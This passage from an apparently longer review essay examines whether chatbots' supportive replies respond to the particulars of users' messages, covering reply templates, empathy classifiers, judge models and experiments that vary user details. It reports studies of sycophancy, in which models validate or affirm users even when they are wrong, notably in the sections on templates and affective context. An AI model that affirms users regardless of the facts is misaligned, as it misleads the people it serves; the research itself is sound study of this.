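| Freelancers with a psychology background | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
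| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The longest pattern matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies in the second study, down from 83% to 90% in the first, but still far above its share of the Reddit comments. The share of human replies it matches depends heavily on who wrote them. The freelancers may have learned in their training what a good supportive reply looks like, and Gueorguieva and colleagues can't rule out that some freelancers used AI.

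The instructions also differed. The freelancers were told to write as a close friend at any length, whereas the first study's models were told to write as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words. A tight limit might push a writer towards a short reply with a little of everything. But it can't have mattered much for GPT-4 Turbo, whose replies averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers'.

In the second study, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared its labels with the human labels from the first study using an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed and false labels. The average score was 0.70. Claude was poor at spotting reappraisal (0.45) and mediocre at validation (0.59), but good at questions (0.81) and self-disclosure (0.83), which turn out to matter most.

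### What the longest pattern really tests

Pattern 5 is less strict than it looks. After the required opening, a reply can use the seven tactics in its two repeating groups, `[VXER]` and `[AIP]`, in any order and still match. Only a question, an offer of help or a personal story can prevent a match, if it comes before the pattern is complete. For example, adding "What was he like?" to the end of the stock reply about the dog would stop it from matching.

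Between the first pattern and the last, coverage of the freelancers' replies falls from 61% to 40%, while coverage of the models' replies falls by 1 to 7 percentage points. So about a third of the freelancers' replies that opened like the models' went on to ask something, offer something or tell a story of their own.

Models begin by reflecting the user's situation and feelings, then move on to advice or information, and rarely depart from this template. In the first study, 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, as did 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. None of the three models disclosed anything about itself, while 17% of the freelancers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments included some self-disclosure.

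That 68% probably explains much of the very low match on Reddit. A comment that begins "I lost my dog last year too" fails to match at its first letter, even if the rest suits the person well. A model has never had a dog, so it can't honestly begin that way. So the gap between 6% and 83% is a poor measure of how much more closely people respond to what someone said.

The missing questions are more relevant to tracking, because a supporter who doesn't ask can only guess at what the message left out, such as whether the dog's owner lives alone. But the studies gave the models little reason to ask, since each model wrote a single reply that nobody would answer. In real conversations with older models, *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found questions in 25% to 34% of the models' turns, compared with 42% of human supporters' turns.

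### What goes into the template

Paraphrasing appeared in at least 95% of every model's replies in both studies, so the template nearly always includes something from the user's message, though perhaps not much. Under the coding guide, both "You said you just left your job" and "You must be terrified" count as paraphrasing, even though the second repeats no facts.

Gueorguieva and colleagues print one reply in full, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to someone who evidently flies into rages over a video game and has begun to self-harm. It opens by naming the rage, the game and the self-harm, then suggests time limits, mindfulness, exercise, positive self-talk, talking to someone and professional help. Several of these suggestions mention gaming sessions, so the list is partly tailored to the message. But the reply never mentions the self-harm again, and it suggests a therapist, last on the list, for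 anger that becomes "too much to handle". A player who only swore at the screen could have received the same six suggestions, so the advice barely depends on the self-harm, the most serious thing in the message.

Models seem to give long lists like this regularly. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a comparison of support for people facing verbal harassment, models offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, while human supporters offered 1.3. Someone who makes only one suggestion has to choose it for the person, but a list of five or six has a good chance of including something that suits almost anybody.

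Models also seem to respond to feelings more readily than to circumstances. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compares support for caregivers from online peers with replies from AI prompted to sound like a peer. The AI used words for anxiety about four times as often as the peers and words for sadness about twice as often, but it used words about health about 40% less often. This is consistent with the AI responding more to the caregiver's mood than to the illness. However, some of the peers' health words must come from stories about their own families, so the comparison is imperfect.

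Users may be satisfied when a model names their feelings. *Generative Confidants* (2026) finds that in real chats, AI usually answered emotional difficulties by naming the feeling after an opening such as "It sounds like you're going through..." or "That must be very...". The paper suggests that this is probably why participants felt heard.

Individual replies give a more mixed picture. In *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) sent the same messages to four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in twelve conversations each. Even the stock interjections varied somewhat with the stakes. Claude began with "Ugh" when the user had burnt their tongue on hot coffee, and with "Oh god" when the user had permanently lost a large sum of money. When a wild parakeet that used to visit the family's balcony went missing, ChatGPT's reply singled out that the bird knew its name and came when called.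 The reply not only mentioned a detail from the message but also recognized its importance, since this familiarity is what distinguished the parakeet from other wild birds.

When Oliver reminisced about doing track and field at school, particularly the high jump, Claude wrote of "pushing yourself to beat your own times" and Copilot mentioned "the rush of the starting gun", although high jumpers aren't timed and don't start to a gun. Copilot also mentioned the focus before a jump, but most of what both chatbots wrote would fit anyone who had been on a school athletics team. Oliver also points out that responding to a burnt tongue with remarks like "that's the worst" implies that the speaker has burnt theirs too. Gueorguieva and colleagues' coding guide wouldn't count this as self-disclosure, because it requires an explicit reference to the speaker's own life.

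Oliver's examples show that chatbots can pick up a telling detail or overlook one. The examples use only one person's messages, with no altered versions of them, so they can't show how often either happens.

### People have formulas too

Human sympathy is also full of set phrases. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person whose parent had just died or who had lost a job. Each participant had three short text conversations. The researchers then sorted the participants' 29,520 sentences by meaning with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each sentence using only a few features from a fixed set. This produced 128 recurring themes for personal troubles and 128 for troubles at work.

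Many of these themes are familiar phrases, such as "I can't imagine," "I am here for you" and "take it one day at a time." Yet 97.5% of the participants' messages were unique, so people apparently share themes but word them differently. The catalogue may understate how many themes people use, since the messages covered only five troubles.

One theme is asking bereaved people what they wish they had told the person who died. In one conversation, the chatbot playing a bereaved child expressed regret about all the things it had never told its father, and the participant asked, "what did you want him to know the most?" This question is a formula, common enough for the autoencoder to find, but it was also the right thing to ask because it responded to exactly what the chatbot had just said.

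Kumar and colleagues regard empathic communication as an idiom that people can learn, separate from how much empathy they feel. Participants' ratings of their own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well they expressed it. Some participants received feedback from an AI coach after a conversation, mostly to validate feelings, invite the other person to say more and hold back advice. Their scores rose by about one standard deviation. GPT-4o both coached and scored participants on the same six criteria, so they may partly have learned the marking scheme. But independent human raters, who had no such scheme, also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations.

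Coaching didn't make the participants sound like models. Pattern 1 matched 12.5% of all the participants' conversations, and that share didn't rise with coaching. Only 1.3% of conversations after AI coaching repeated a full sentence the coach had recommended, although about a quarter shared some three-word phrase with its examples, such as "tell me more". So people can adopt the same moves without using the same template. Most of the coach's advice would apply to any conversation.

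### Newer models at the same task

The six models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested are now old. Kumar and colleagues offer a partial update. They also had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in 100 conversations each. They scored each message's novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the closest match from another conversation about the same trouble. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, while a random sample of people averaged 0.44. The most empathic tenth of human conversations were more alike, but still averaged at least 0.35.

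The newer models' replies are still much more uniform than people's, but this comparison is between replies to the same trouble. A supporter that tracked details perfectly might say much the same thing to twenty people who had lost a father in similar circumstances. Low novelty would be evidence against tracking only if the messages stayed similar when the details changed.

The mix of moves looks different from the template. Kumar and colleagues matched the models' sentences to the themes in the human catalogue:

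| Share of theme labels | People (random sample) | GPT-4o | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 10.8% | 24.2% | 30.1% to 30.9% |
| Inviting the person to say more | 15.3% | 19.8% | 17.8% to 22.3% |
| Giving advice | 18.9% | 23.8% | 12.7% to 14.4% |

The newer models gave less advice than people did and were slightly more likely to invite the person to say more. Such replies would often not match Pattern 5, because an early question breaks it. The setting is probably part of the reason, since these were conversations in which someone would answer. GPT-4o, which fitted the template well in single replies, invited the person to say more about as often here as the newer models did. Validation took up an even larger share of the newer models' replies, nearly three times the human share.

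### Scripts for clinicians

Medical schools teach formulas for expressing empathy. A common one is NURSE, which *Integrating palliative care with intensive care for critically ill patients* spells out as naming the emotion, expressing understanding, showing respect, offering support and exploring the emotion further. *Learning Language, Un/Learning Empathy in Medical School*, a first-hand account, describes a lecturer telling first-year students to memorise the acronym so that they can *show* empathy. Naming and understanding correspond roughly to paraphrasing and validation, so NURSE and the models' template begin similarly. But NURSE ends with exploring the emotion, which the template leaves out.

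Students disagree about whether learning set phrases for expressing empathy helps. One student in *Being kind in unkind spaces* had to practise sentences of the form "you feel sad, because whatever happened" and found them "a little bit clunky". Another, in *Medical students' experiences when empathizing with patients' emotional issues*, thought that patients quickly notice "textbook" empathy. But students in *Can teaching serious illness communication skills foster multidimensional empathy?* were glad of the NURSE mnemonic because they often wanted to respond but didn't know what to say. Listeners also seem to find such phrases empathic. In *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, actors playing patients rated how empathic each student was, and their ratings correlated most strongly with whether the student had used phrases that express empathy.

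Experienced doctors can tailor the same moves to the patient. *Facilitators Associated With Building and Sustaining Therapeutic Alliance in Advanced Pediatric Cancer* quotes an oncologist who named an emotion by saying "You just got the most nervous look on your face." Another imagined aloud how hard things must be for a family "because you've lost a lot of friends". The student's clunky sentence also used "because", but the oncologist followed the word with a detail from that family's life.

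What follows an empathic statement also matters. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* covers 68 meetings between doctors and the families of very sick children, in which doctors made 364 empathic statements of the NURSE kind. It classes 38.5% of these as "buried", nearly always because a doctor went straight on to medical talk and left the family no room to respond. The models' template also moves from validation to advice or information. The comparison is loose, because a reader can pause over a written reply in a way that a family in a meeting can't. Still, a dog owner who has just read that there is no wrong way to grieve may not want a list of coping strategies in the next line.

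### Whether a template is a fault

Gueorguieva and colleagues call their account descriptive and warn against picturing the models' replies as an automated voicemail message. They also argue that a model that responds the same way to every type of situation must be failing to account for some of the situation's features. Their argument is right about the choice of moves, but the wording can still vary.

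Models also vary their choice of empathic moves somewhat. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that models soothed and endorsed more when a user was venting than when the user wanted advice. This adjusts the reply to the kind of request, but not to the particulars of the user's trouble.

Validation is the part of a reply most likely to be wrong for a particular user, because every model included it in at least 89% of its replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm users even when they are wrong. Some posts in their second study came from a forum for confessions, where at least a few writers had presumably done something that nobody should endorse.

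However, the label V in the string of letters covers two rather different kinds of statement. "That's hard" is safe to say to nearly anyone in distress, but "You're not overreacting" is true of only some people. A model that tracked what users said would write the second only to those whose reaction fitted what had happened to them.

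## Whether empathy measures can detect attention to detail

A measure has to compare the reply with the message to tell whether "You're not overreacting" is fitting or unfounded. Researchers mostly score empathy by asking people to rate it, running a classifier trained on EPITOME labels, or giving a judge model a rubric (written scoring criteria). The replies to the dog's owner provide a simple test of all these methods. If someone rewrote the reply about the bed, the bowl and the collar to be exactly as warm as the stock reply, a measure that can detect attention to detail should still score it higher.

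### Asking people

A single question, such as "How empathic is this reply?", leaves raters to decide what "empathic" means. Lahnala and colleagues found language-processing studies that never define empathy, and some that associate it with politeness, which a stock reply can also show. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 systems in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* and criticised the field for tending to rely on one empathy score that other researchers can't reproduce.

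Adding questions doesn't necessarily help. Empathetic Dialogues, a widely used dataset, has three: whether the reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings, whether it was appropriate and on topic, and whether it was easy to understand. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts answer these questions about 50 conversations. Each question had a variance inflation factor above 10. This factor is 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in one answer that the other answers predict, so they predicted more than 90% of it. The "empathy" score therefore added very little information to the scores for relevance and fluency.

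Raters can distinguish how warm a reply is from how well it fits the person when the replies differ enough and raters are asked about both. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) built a system that draws on a person's earlier Reddit posts when writing supportive replies, and compared it with three alternatives. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology rated the replies from 1 to 5, separately for empathy and personalisation. Fifty people who had sought support also rated replies to their own posts.

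| System | Empathy (experts) | Personalisation (experts) | Empathy (seekers) | Personalisation (seekers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with earlier posts | 3.80 | 3.01 | 3.76 | 3.12 |
| MentalAgora | 3.37 | 3.36 | 3.24 | 3.40 |
| ES-VR | 3.88 | 3.28 | 3.80 | 3.46 |
| MindTailor | 4.20 | 3.48 | 3.98 | 3.70 |

Both the seekers and the experts found the plain prompt's replies more empathic but less personalised than those of MentalAgora, a system in which several simulated counsellors debate the answer. Ratings of empathy alone would therefore have favoured the less personalised system. The difference in personalisation is clear in the experts' ratings, but in the seekers' ratings it is too small to be sure of with 50 people.

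A personalisation score records raters' impressions, so it doesn't measure how much a system used what it knew about the person. Raters found MentalAgora's replies more personal than the plain prompt's, even though only the plain prompt had the person's earlier posts to draw on.

### Classifiers trained on EPITOME labels

The classifier that Sharma and colleagues built for EPITOME contains two encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers. One processes the user's post and the other processes the reply. Another layer combines their outputs, and the classifier then assigns the reply a level on each scale. This design allows the user's post to affect the score.

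*Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an empathy classifier uses the message that a reply is answering. The researchers first built a second classifier that never receives the message. It compares each sentence of the reply with empathic phrases from the training data and bases its score on the closest match. It matched the human labels more often than the original did on all three scales (88.3% against 79.4% for emotional reactions), although its F1 scores were clearly lower on two of them. A classifier can therefore predict most of the labels without the message. This is partly a weakness of the dataset, since training does little to make a classifier use the message if it can do well without it.

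They then took 1,000 small-talk conversations and 1,000 technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, and added a stock phrase to a reply in each. With phrases like "I know how you feel" or "I'm sorry", the original classifier detected an emotional reaction in 997 of the small-talk replies and 992 of the technical ones. With "I feel the same way", it marked 990 and 989 as empathic on the interpretations scale. A classifier that took the conversation into account would surely have rejected more than about 1% of these replies, although a few of the labels may be defensible, since someone whose computer won't start might welcome an "I'm sorry".

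Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, reached a similar result while checking something else. Jisun retrained the EPITOME classifier and used it to score replies by three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, to forty prompts from people seeking emotional support and forty neutral prompts. The classifier's affective scores, which correspond to EPITOME's emotional reactions, were much higher for the replies to emotional prompts. But the classifier also received the prompts and might have been responding to the emotion in those, so Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder and scored the replies again.

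| Model that wrote the replies | Gap with the real message | Gap with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The gaps, measured in standard deviations, hardly changed when a placeholder replaced the message. This reassured Jisun because it meant that the score reflected the reply, but it's a serious limitation for measuring tracking. If the classifier can recognise warmth just as well without the message, it will probably give the stock reply much the same affective score whether the recipient lost a dog or a husband. However, the replies compared were very different, and the message might still matter a little when replies are more alike.

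The cognitive score, based on EPITOME's interpretations scale, should be more useful here because it concerns understanding. But in a test on 617 labelled replies, Jisun's classifier never predicted the middle level, so its output was close to a yes-or-no judgment of understanding. Only 23 of the replies belonged at that level, so the classifier had probably seen few examples of it in training. Jisun gets a finer score by weighting the levels by their probabilities, so that a reply with a 30% chance of level 0 and a 70% chance of level 2 scores 1.4. This captures small differences, but the classifier still hasn't learned to recognize partial understanding.

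The classifier also cuts off each text after 64 tokens, roughly the first 50 English words. The reply about the bed and the bowl just about fits. GPT-4 Turbo's replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study averaged 234 words, so the classifier would miss about four-fifths of a typical one, including most of the advice.

### Sixteen pairs with matched warmth

Jisun also ran the test that matters most for tracking, using 16 emotional prompts. For each prompt, Jisun wrote two replies that differed only in the middle. One middle named the person's specific experience, and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. For the dog's owner, the specific middle might be "You keep listening for him at the door" and the generic one "Losing a pet is very painful."

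The cognitive classifier scored the specific reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, by an average of only 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 2. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16) and was clear only for the few starkest contrasts. The affective scores were 0.09 lower for the specific replies, which suggests that warmth was fairly well matched, though Jisun notes that this doesn't formally prove it was equal.

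Sixteen pairs are too few to conclude that the classifier can't detect specific understanding. The average difference was 0.38 of the standard deviation of the differences. By a standard power calculation, a study would need about 56 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and 16 pairs would reliably detect only an effect about twice as large. So the classifier may be slightly sensitive to specific understanding, but it would still be a poor way to score individual replies because it got nearly a third of the pairs the wrong way round. The pairs are also based on one person's idea of what understanding looks like.

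Jisun then asked six unpaid volunteers to compare a separate set of hand-written pairs of replies, eight differing in warmth and eight in understanding. Excluding answers of "same", they chose the warmer reply 23 times out of 42 and the more understanding one 21 times out of 47, about what guessing would produce. Since they were also near chance on warmth, which readers usually notice, their failure is weak evidence about understanding in particular. The volunteers may not have been paying much attention, or the differences may have been too subtle. If they were too subtle, the 16 pairs that Jisun used with the classifier might have the same problem.

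An unchanged cognitive score therefore doesn't show that understanding stayed the same. So Jisun treats some of the paper's results, from experiments that steered models towards greater understanding, as unmeasurable rather than as evidence that steering had no effect. The same caution should apply to any study that finds two chatbots equal on interpretations and concludes that they understood users equally well.

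### Judge models

A judge model is given the message, the reply and a rubric, and writes a score. Because it processes all three together and has learned from far more text than an EPITOME classifier, it should be better able to detect whether the reply fits the message. Jisun had two judge models, GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, rate the three models' replies from 1 to 7 for affective and cognitive empathy. Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.70 and 0.84 for affective empathy. For cognitive empathy, it was 0.44 for Gemma's replies, 0.24 for Llama's and −0.02 for Qwen's, which is no better than chance.

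Jisun ran the second judge at a setting that makes its scores partly random, which would lower agreement. But the setting applied to both kinds of score, so it can't easily explain why agreement was much worse on understanding. GPT-4o also gave much higher cognitive scores to replies to emotional prompts than to replies to neutral ones for all three models, while the second judge did this only for Gemma. A researcher who used only one judge could therefore reach quite different conclusions about understanding, depending on the judge.

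Length affects the scores too. In one of Jisun's experiments, each extra word in a reply raised GPT-4o's cognitive rating by 0.0067 points, so 100 extra words would add about two-thirds of a point if the trend held. Replies that address the details of someone's situation are usually longer, so a judge that rewards length would rate them higher even if it ignored those details.

Two replies in the paper illustrate what GPT-4o's ratings can miss. Both answered a user who had written that their sibling wouldn't talk to them after an argument the year before. The replies shared little wording but made the same empathic moves, and GPT-4o rated them almost identically. But one told the user "it's not your fault", although the message didn't contain enough information to tell whether that was true.

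### How well judge models agree with experts

The best evidence in favour of judge models comes from Kumar and colleagues, who studied 200 conversations using 21 questions from four question sets. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three judge models answered the questions. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used for most of the analysis. It was only 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers.

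The comparison slightly favors Gemini because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of all three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared each expert with another individual expert. Even so, Gemini was clearly much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were, and it tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other.

The results for individual questions are more informative about tracking:

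| Question about the reply | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it encourage the person to elaborate? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it use paraphrasing to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
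| Is it appropriate and on topic? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agree most about features they can see directly in the text, such as questions and advice. They agree much less about understanding, so there is no firm standard for testing a judge model's ratings of it. A response can also score well on the paraphrasing question just by mentioning what the user said. A judge that answered this question perfectly would give full marks to "I'm so sorry that you lost your dog this morning after fourteen years" followed by stock advice.

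None of the 21 questions is about whether the reply would suit someone else equally well. The closest is whether the reply was appropriate and on topic, and this is one of the questions on which Gemini agreed least with the experts. Most of the replies were probably on topic, and kappa is lower when ratings vary little. Even so, this result is little evidence that judge models are good at assessing how well a reply fits what the user said.

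Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, explains in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that models do well because they have learned "the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". This skill is useful for coaching people, but a judge could also rate a reply by its grammar and idioms without checking it against the user's message.

In at least one case, the experts penalised a reply for being generic. A supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts marked this as dismissive because it turned the person's trouble into something everyone experiences. The judge models agreed with the experts that the supporter never showed understanding in that conversation, but some crowd workers thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The reply was also rather cold, so the example doesn't show that experts or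 judge models would object to a warm but generic reply.

Agreement with experts may not be the right goal. For one dataset, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who received the support. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to the recipients' ratings (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because crowd workers and recipients both rate generously. It could also mean experts overlook something recipients value. Either way, a judge model that imitates experts isn't necessarily measuring whether the person felt understood.

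### Pairs that differ in tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, validated a newer set of evaluators. They trained several classifiers on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings and compared them with two judge models. People rated individual replies from 1 to 5, and the median ratings determined which of two replies to the same question counted as more empathic. Shi and colleagues compared replies in pairs because raters differed greatly in generosity but tended to agree on which reply was better.

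GPT-4o matched the human ordering 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it 80% of the time, but these figures combine two very different tasks. The evaluator compared an empathic reply either with a colder one of similar length and content or with a short neutral answer.

| Evaluator | Similar length and content | Short neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
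| Best of the trained classifiers | 60.7% | 90.7% |

So the evaluators almost always recognised an obvious difference but did little better than chance when the replies were similar. The left-hand figures somewhat understate their performance because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. Those figures were even lower, at 50% to 55%, for questions about everyday life as opposed to factual ones.

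Even the difficult pairs don't test attention to detail. In one example, the user has packed all their kitchen utensils and has no fork for their takeaway. The empathic reply says how frustrating it is to have packed the utensils, while the colder one says that these things happen to everyone. Both then suggest chopsticks or asking a neighbour, so the tone varies while the practical help stays the same. A test of attention to detail would need to hold the tone constant and vary how well the reply fits what the user said. Evaluators that struggle to detect a difference in tone seem unlikely to do much better at detecting one in specificity, but Shi and colleagues' results don't establish this. They say future work should test whether their evaluators capture appropriate understanding or only surface warmth.

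### Keeping the reply and changing the user

*EMPA* gives its judge model a detailed profile of a simulated user, including what kind of support the user wants. One profile describes Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has left her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam and whose mock scores aren't improving. Above all, she wants someone to understand why she made this choice. She doesn't want study tips, and slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her.

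The judge scores each turn for progress and harm on three dimensions: understanding the user, responding to their emotions and strengthening their motivation. It must quote evidence for any nonzero score. The rubric is unusually demanding about specifics. Merely repeating what the user said earns nothing for understanding, correctly validating an emotion they expressed earns 1 point, and recognising a deeper emotion they haven't expressed earns 3. The judge must also deduct points for showy or formulaic empathy on all three dimensions.

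A formula then weights these points by what the user needs. The user's unmet needs form a vector *P*, with one negative number for each dimension, and the judge's points form another vector *v*. The score for the turn is

Δ*E* = *v* · (−*P* / ‖*P*‖),

which is the part of the reply's effect that goes in the direction the user needs. For example, suppose a user's needs are (−3, −12, −4), so that emotional support matters most. The length of this vector is 13. A reply that earns 3 points for emotion and nothing else scores 3 × 12/13, or about 2.8. If the user's needs were (−12, −3, −4) instead, so that understanding mattered most, the same reply with the same points would score 3 × 3/13, or about 0.7.

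*EMPA* tested whether the score depends on the user by taking 251 replies that had suited their users and rescoring them, unchanged, after reversing some of the users' priorities. The average score fell by 1.22 from 2.61. Scores fell in 72.5% of cases, but the median drop was only 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for most of the average drop.

A further comparison suggests that the formula is responsible for much of this. With the same rubric scores from the judge but a simple weighted sum in place of the formula, the average drop shrank to 0.09 and 44% of the scores hardly changed. So the judge seems to have given many replies about the same points whoever the user was, and the formula then lowered the total because the user's stated needs had changed. This is a sensible way to build needs into a score, but it is weaker evidence that a judge model can tell when a reply doesn't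 fit the user.

In a second check, *EMPA* replaced 98 replies with empty substitutes, such as emotional platitudes, motivational slogans that ignored the situation, and psychological jargon. The full method scored the substitutes 4.36 lower on average than the original replies. A judge without a rubric scored them 1.65 higher on average, and lower in only a quarter of cases. If this result holds up, it's a warning for any study that simply asks a model how empathic a reply is. However, the paper describes this baseline as a direct judge in one place and as a measure of intensity alone in another, so it's unclear exactly what it scored. The full method also had an advantage, because its rubric explicitly penalises such replies.

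Both checks use simulated users, and the paper presents its human review only as a supplementary pilot. The checks show that the score moves in the direction its designers intended, but not whether real people with those needs would have been equally disappointed by the replies.

### Controls for a measure of tracking

A test must first match the replies for warmth, because classifiers and judge models readily detect large differences in warmth, which could be mistaken for differences in how well the replies fit what the user said. Jisun's method, which gives two replies the same opening and closing and changes only the middle, is a good start. A larger study could have independent readers confirm that the two versions are equally warm and that one is more specific. It would also need more pairs, probably at least the 56 or so that Jisun's result implies.

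Replies should also match in length. Researchers can adjust for length statistically afterwards, but matching is safer because a longer reply may differ in other ways too. If an EPITOME classifier processes only the first 64 tokens, the specific part also needs to appear within them.

The most direct control is to pair replies with the wrong message. Take two messages, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the replies written for them, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Score all four combinations and calculate

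*D* = *S*(*m*₁, *r*₁) + *S*(*m*₂, *r*₂) − *S*(*m*₁, *r*₂) − *S*(*m*₂, *r*₁).

If the measure ignores the message, each reply gets the same score in both pairings and *D* is zero. A bonus for warmth or length also cancels out, because each reply's score is added once and subtracted once, but it cancels completely only if the bonus is the same for both messages. A judge might value warmth more after a death than after a missed train, so the messages should be about equally serious, and it is still worth matching the replies for warmth and length.

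Han and colleagues ran something close to this control. They had MindTailor write replies using other people's post histories, and a judge model compared these with replies based on the person's own history. The judge model picked the reply based on the right history 78% of the time, an encouraging result that suggests it can detect when a reply was meant for someone else. But they chose histories that were as different as possible, and they didn't match the replies for warmth or length. In a separate check, the same judge model picked the same reply as people 74% of the time when asked which was better.

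How much the control can show depends on the choice of wrong message. An Ubuntu help request fits "I know how you feel" so poorly that any measure should pass, which makes the EPITOME classifier's failure there stronger evidence against it. A widow's message is harder, but a judge could still reject the reply about the bed and the bowl because the widow never mentioned a dog. The hardest test would use another owner whose dog died that morning after fourteen years, but who had chosen to have it put down. Both replies could then mention the dog, the fourteen years and the belongings, and the measure would have to distinguish the one that responded to the owner's guilt.

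## Experiments that change what the user says

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's replies depend on the details of a message by changing one detail and comparing the replies. Any difference beyond what resampling the reply and rewording the message produce must come from that detail, which makes this the most direct test of tracking that doesn't involve looking inside the model. Deleting a sentence from the message works in a similar way. Pairing replies with the wrong messages instead tests whether a measure of empathy can detect how well a reply fits.

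Most experiments of this kind change who the user is, what mood they are in or how openly they express a feeling. Very few change a fact about what happened to the user, although that would be the best test of whether the model's expressed empathy tracks the specifics of what the user said.

### Who the user is

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), Malik, Karnaze and colleagues gave four models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and varied the description of the person telling them. The description could include one of six age bands, one of four genders and one of eight cultures, or leave any of these out, which makes 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 personas and 94,500 pairings of a persona with an account.

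The models first had to name the emotion in each account, with any giveaway emotion word masked. They then wrote a reply to the unmasked account, which the researchers scored with EPITOME. The effect of an attribute *a*, such as being male, is

τ(*a*) = E[*Y*(*s*, *a*) − *Y*(*s*, ∅)],

where *Y* is the score, *s* is the account and ∅ means that the model received no description. E stands for the average over all the accounts. If a reply scores 1.2 when the user is male and 1.5 when the model knows nothing about them, that account contributes −0.3 to the average. A second analysis compared personas with and without the attribute while the other attributes varied too.

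The replies did depend on the description. Stating only the user's gender shifted LLaMA-3-70B's EPITOME scores by between −0.61 and 0.13, depending on the gender. Describing the user only as 55 or older lowered its explorations score by 0.67, a large drop on a scale from 0 to 2. But when the description could also include gender and culture, being 55 or older lowered the score by just 0.003. So the effect of a detail can depend heavily on what else the description includes, and an experiment with only one detail may be a poor guide to real messages, which contain many.

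LLaMA-3-70B also changed its wording, using "filial" and "piety" unusually often when the user came from a Confucian culture, and "lgbtq" when the user was gender-queer. The instructions may explain some of this, since Malik and colleagues describe the task as writing a response tailored to the persona. They also acknowledge that prompt wording and sampling can make replies vary.

Whether a change like this is appropriate depends on what the user described. If a user is angry that their brother broke their bike, the advice can reasonably depend on age, because a ten-year-old might need help telling a parent and a forty-year-old wouldn't. But a remark about filial piety would be a guess based on where the user comes from. Malik and colleagues conclude that for Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American personas, the models overemphasised culture, which reduced the emotional depth of their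 replies. The EPITOME scores can't be used to tell appropriate changes from stereotyped ones.

### What mood the user is in

A user's mood seems more relevant to empathy than their nationality, but it can also affect parts of a reply that it shouldn't. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether it changes a model's verdict on what the user did. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to each post under three conditions:

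1. The model commented on the actions of an unnamed "narrator". The researchers worded this request in five ways and took the majority verdict.
2. The model received the same post as a user's own message, with no request to evaluate anything.
3. The model received the user's message along with a note that the user had recently been feeling sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

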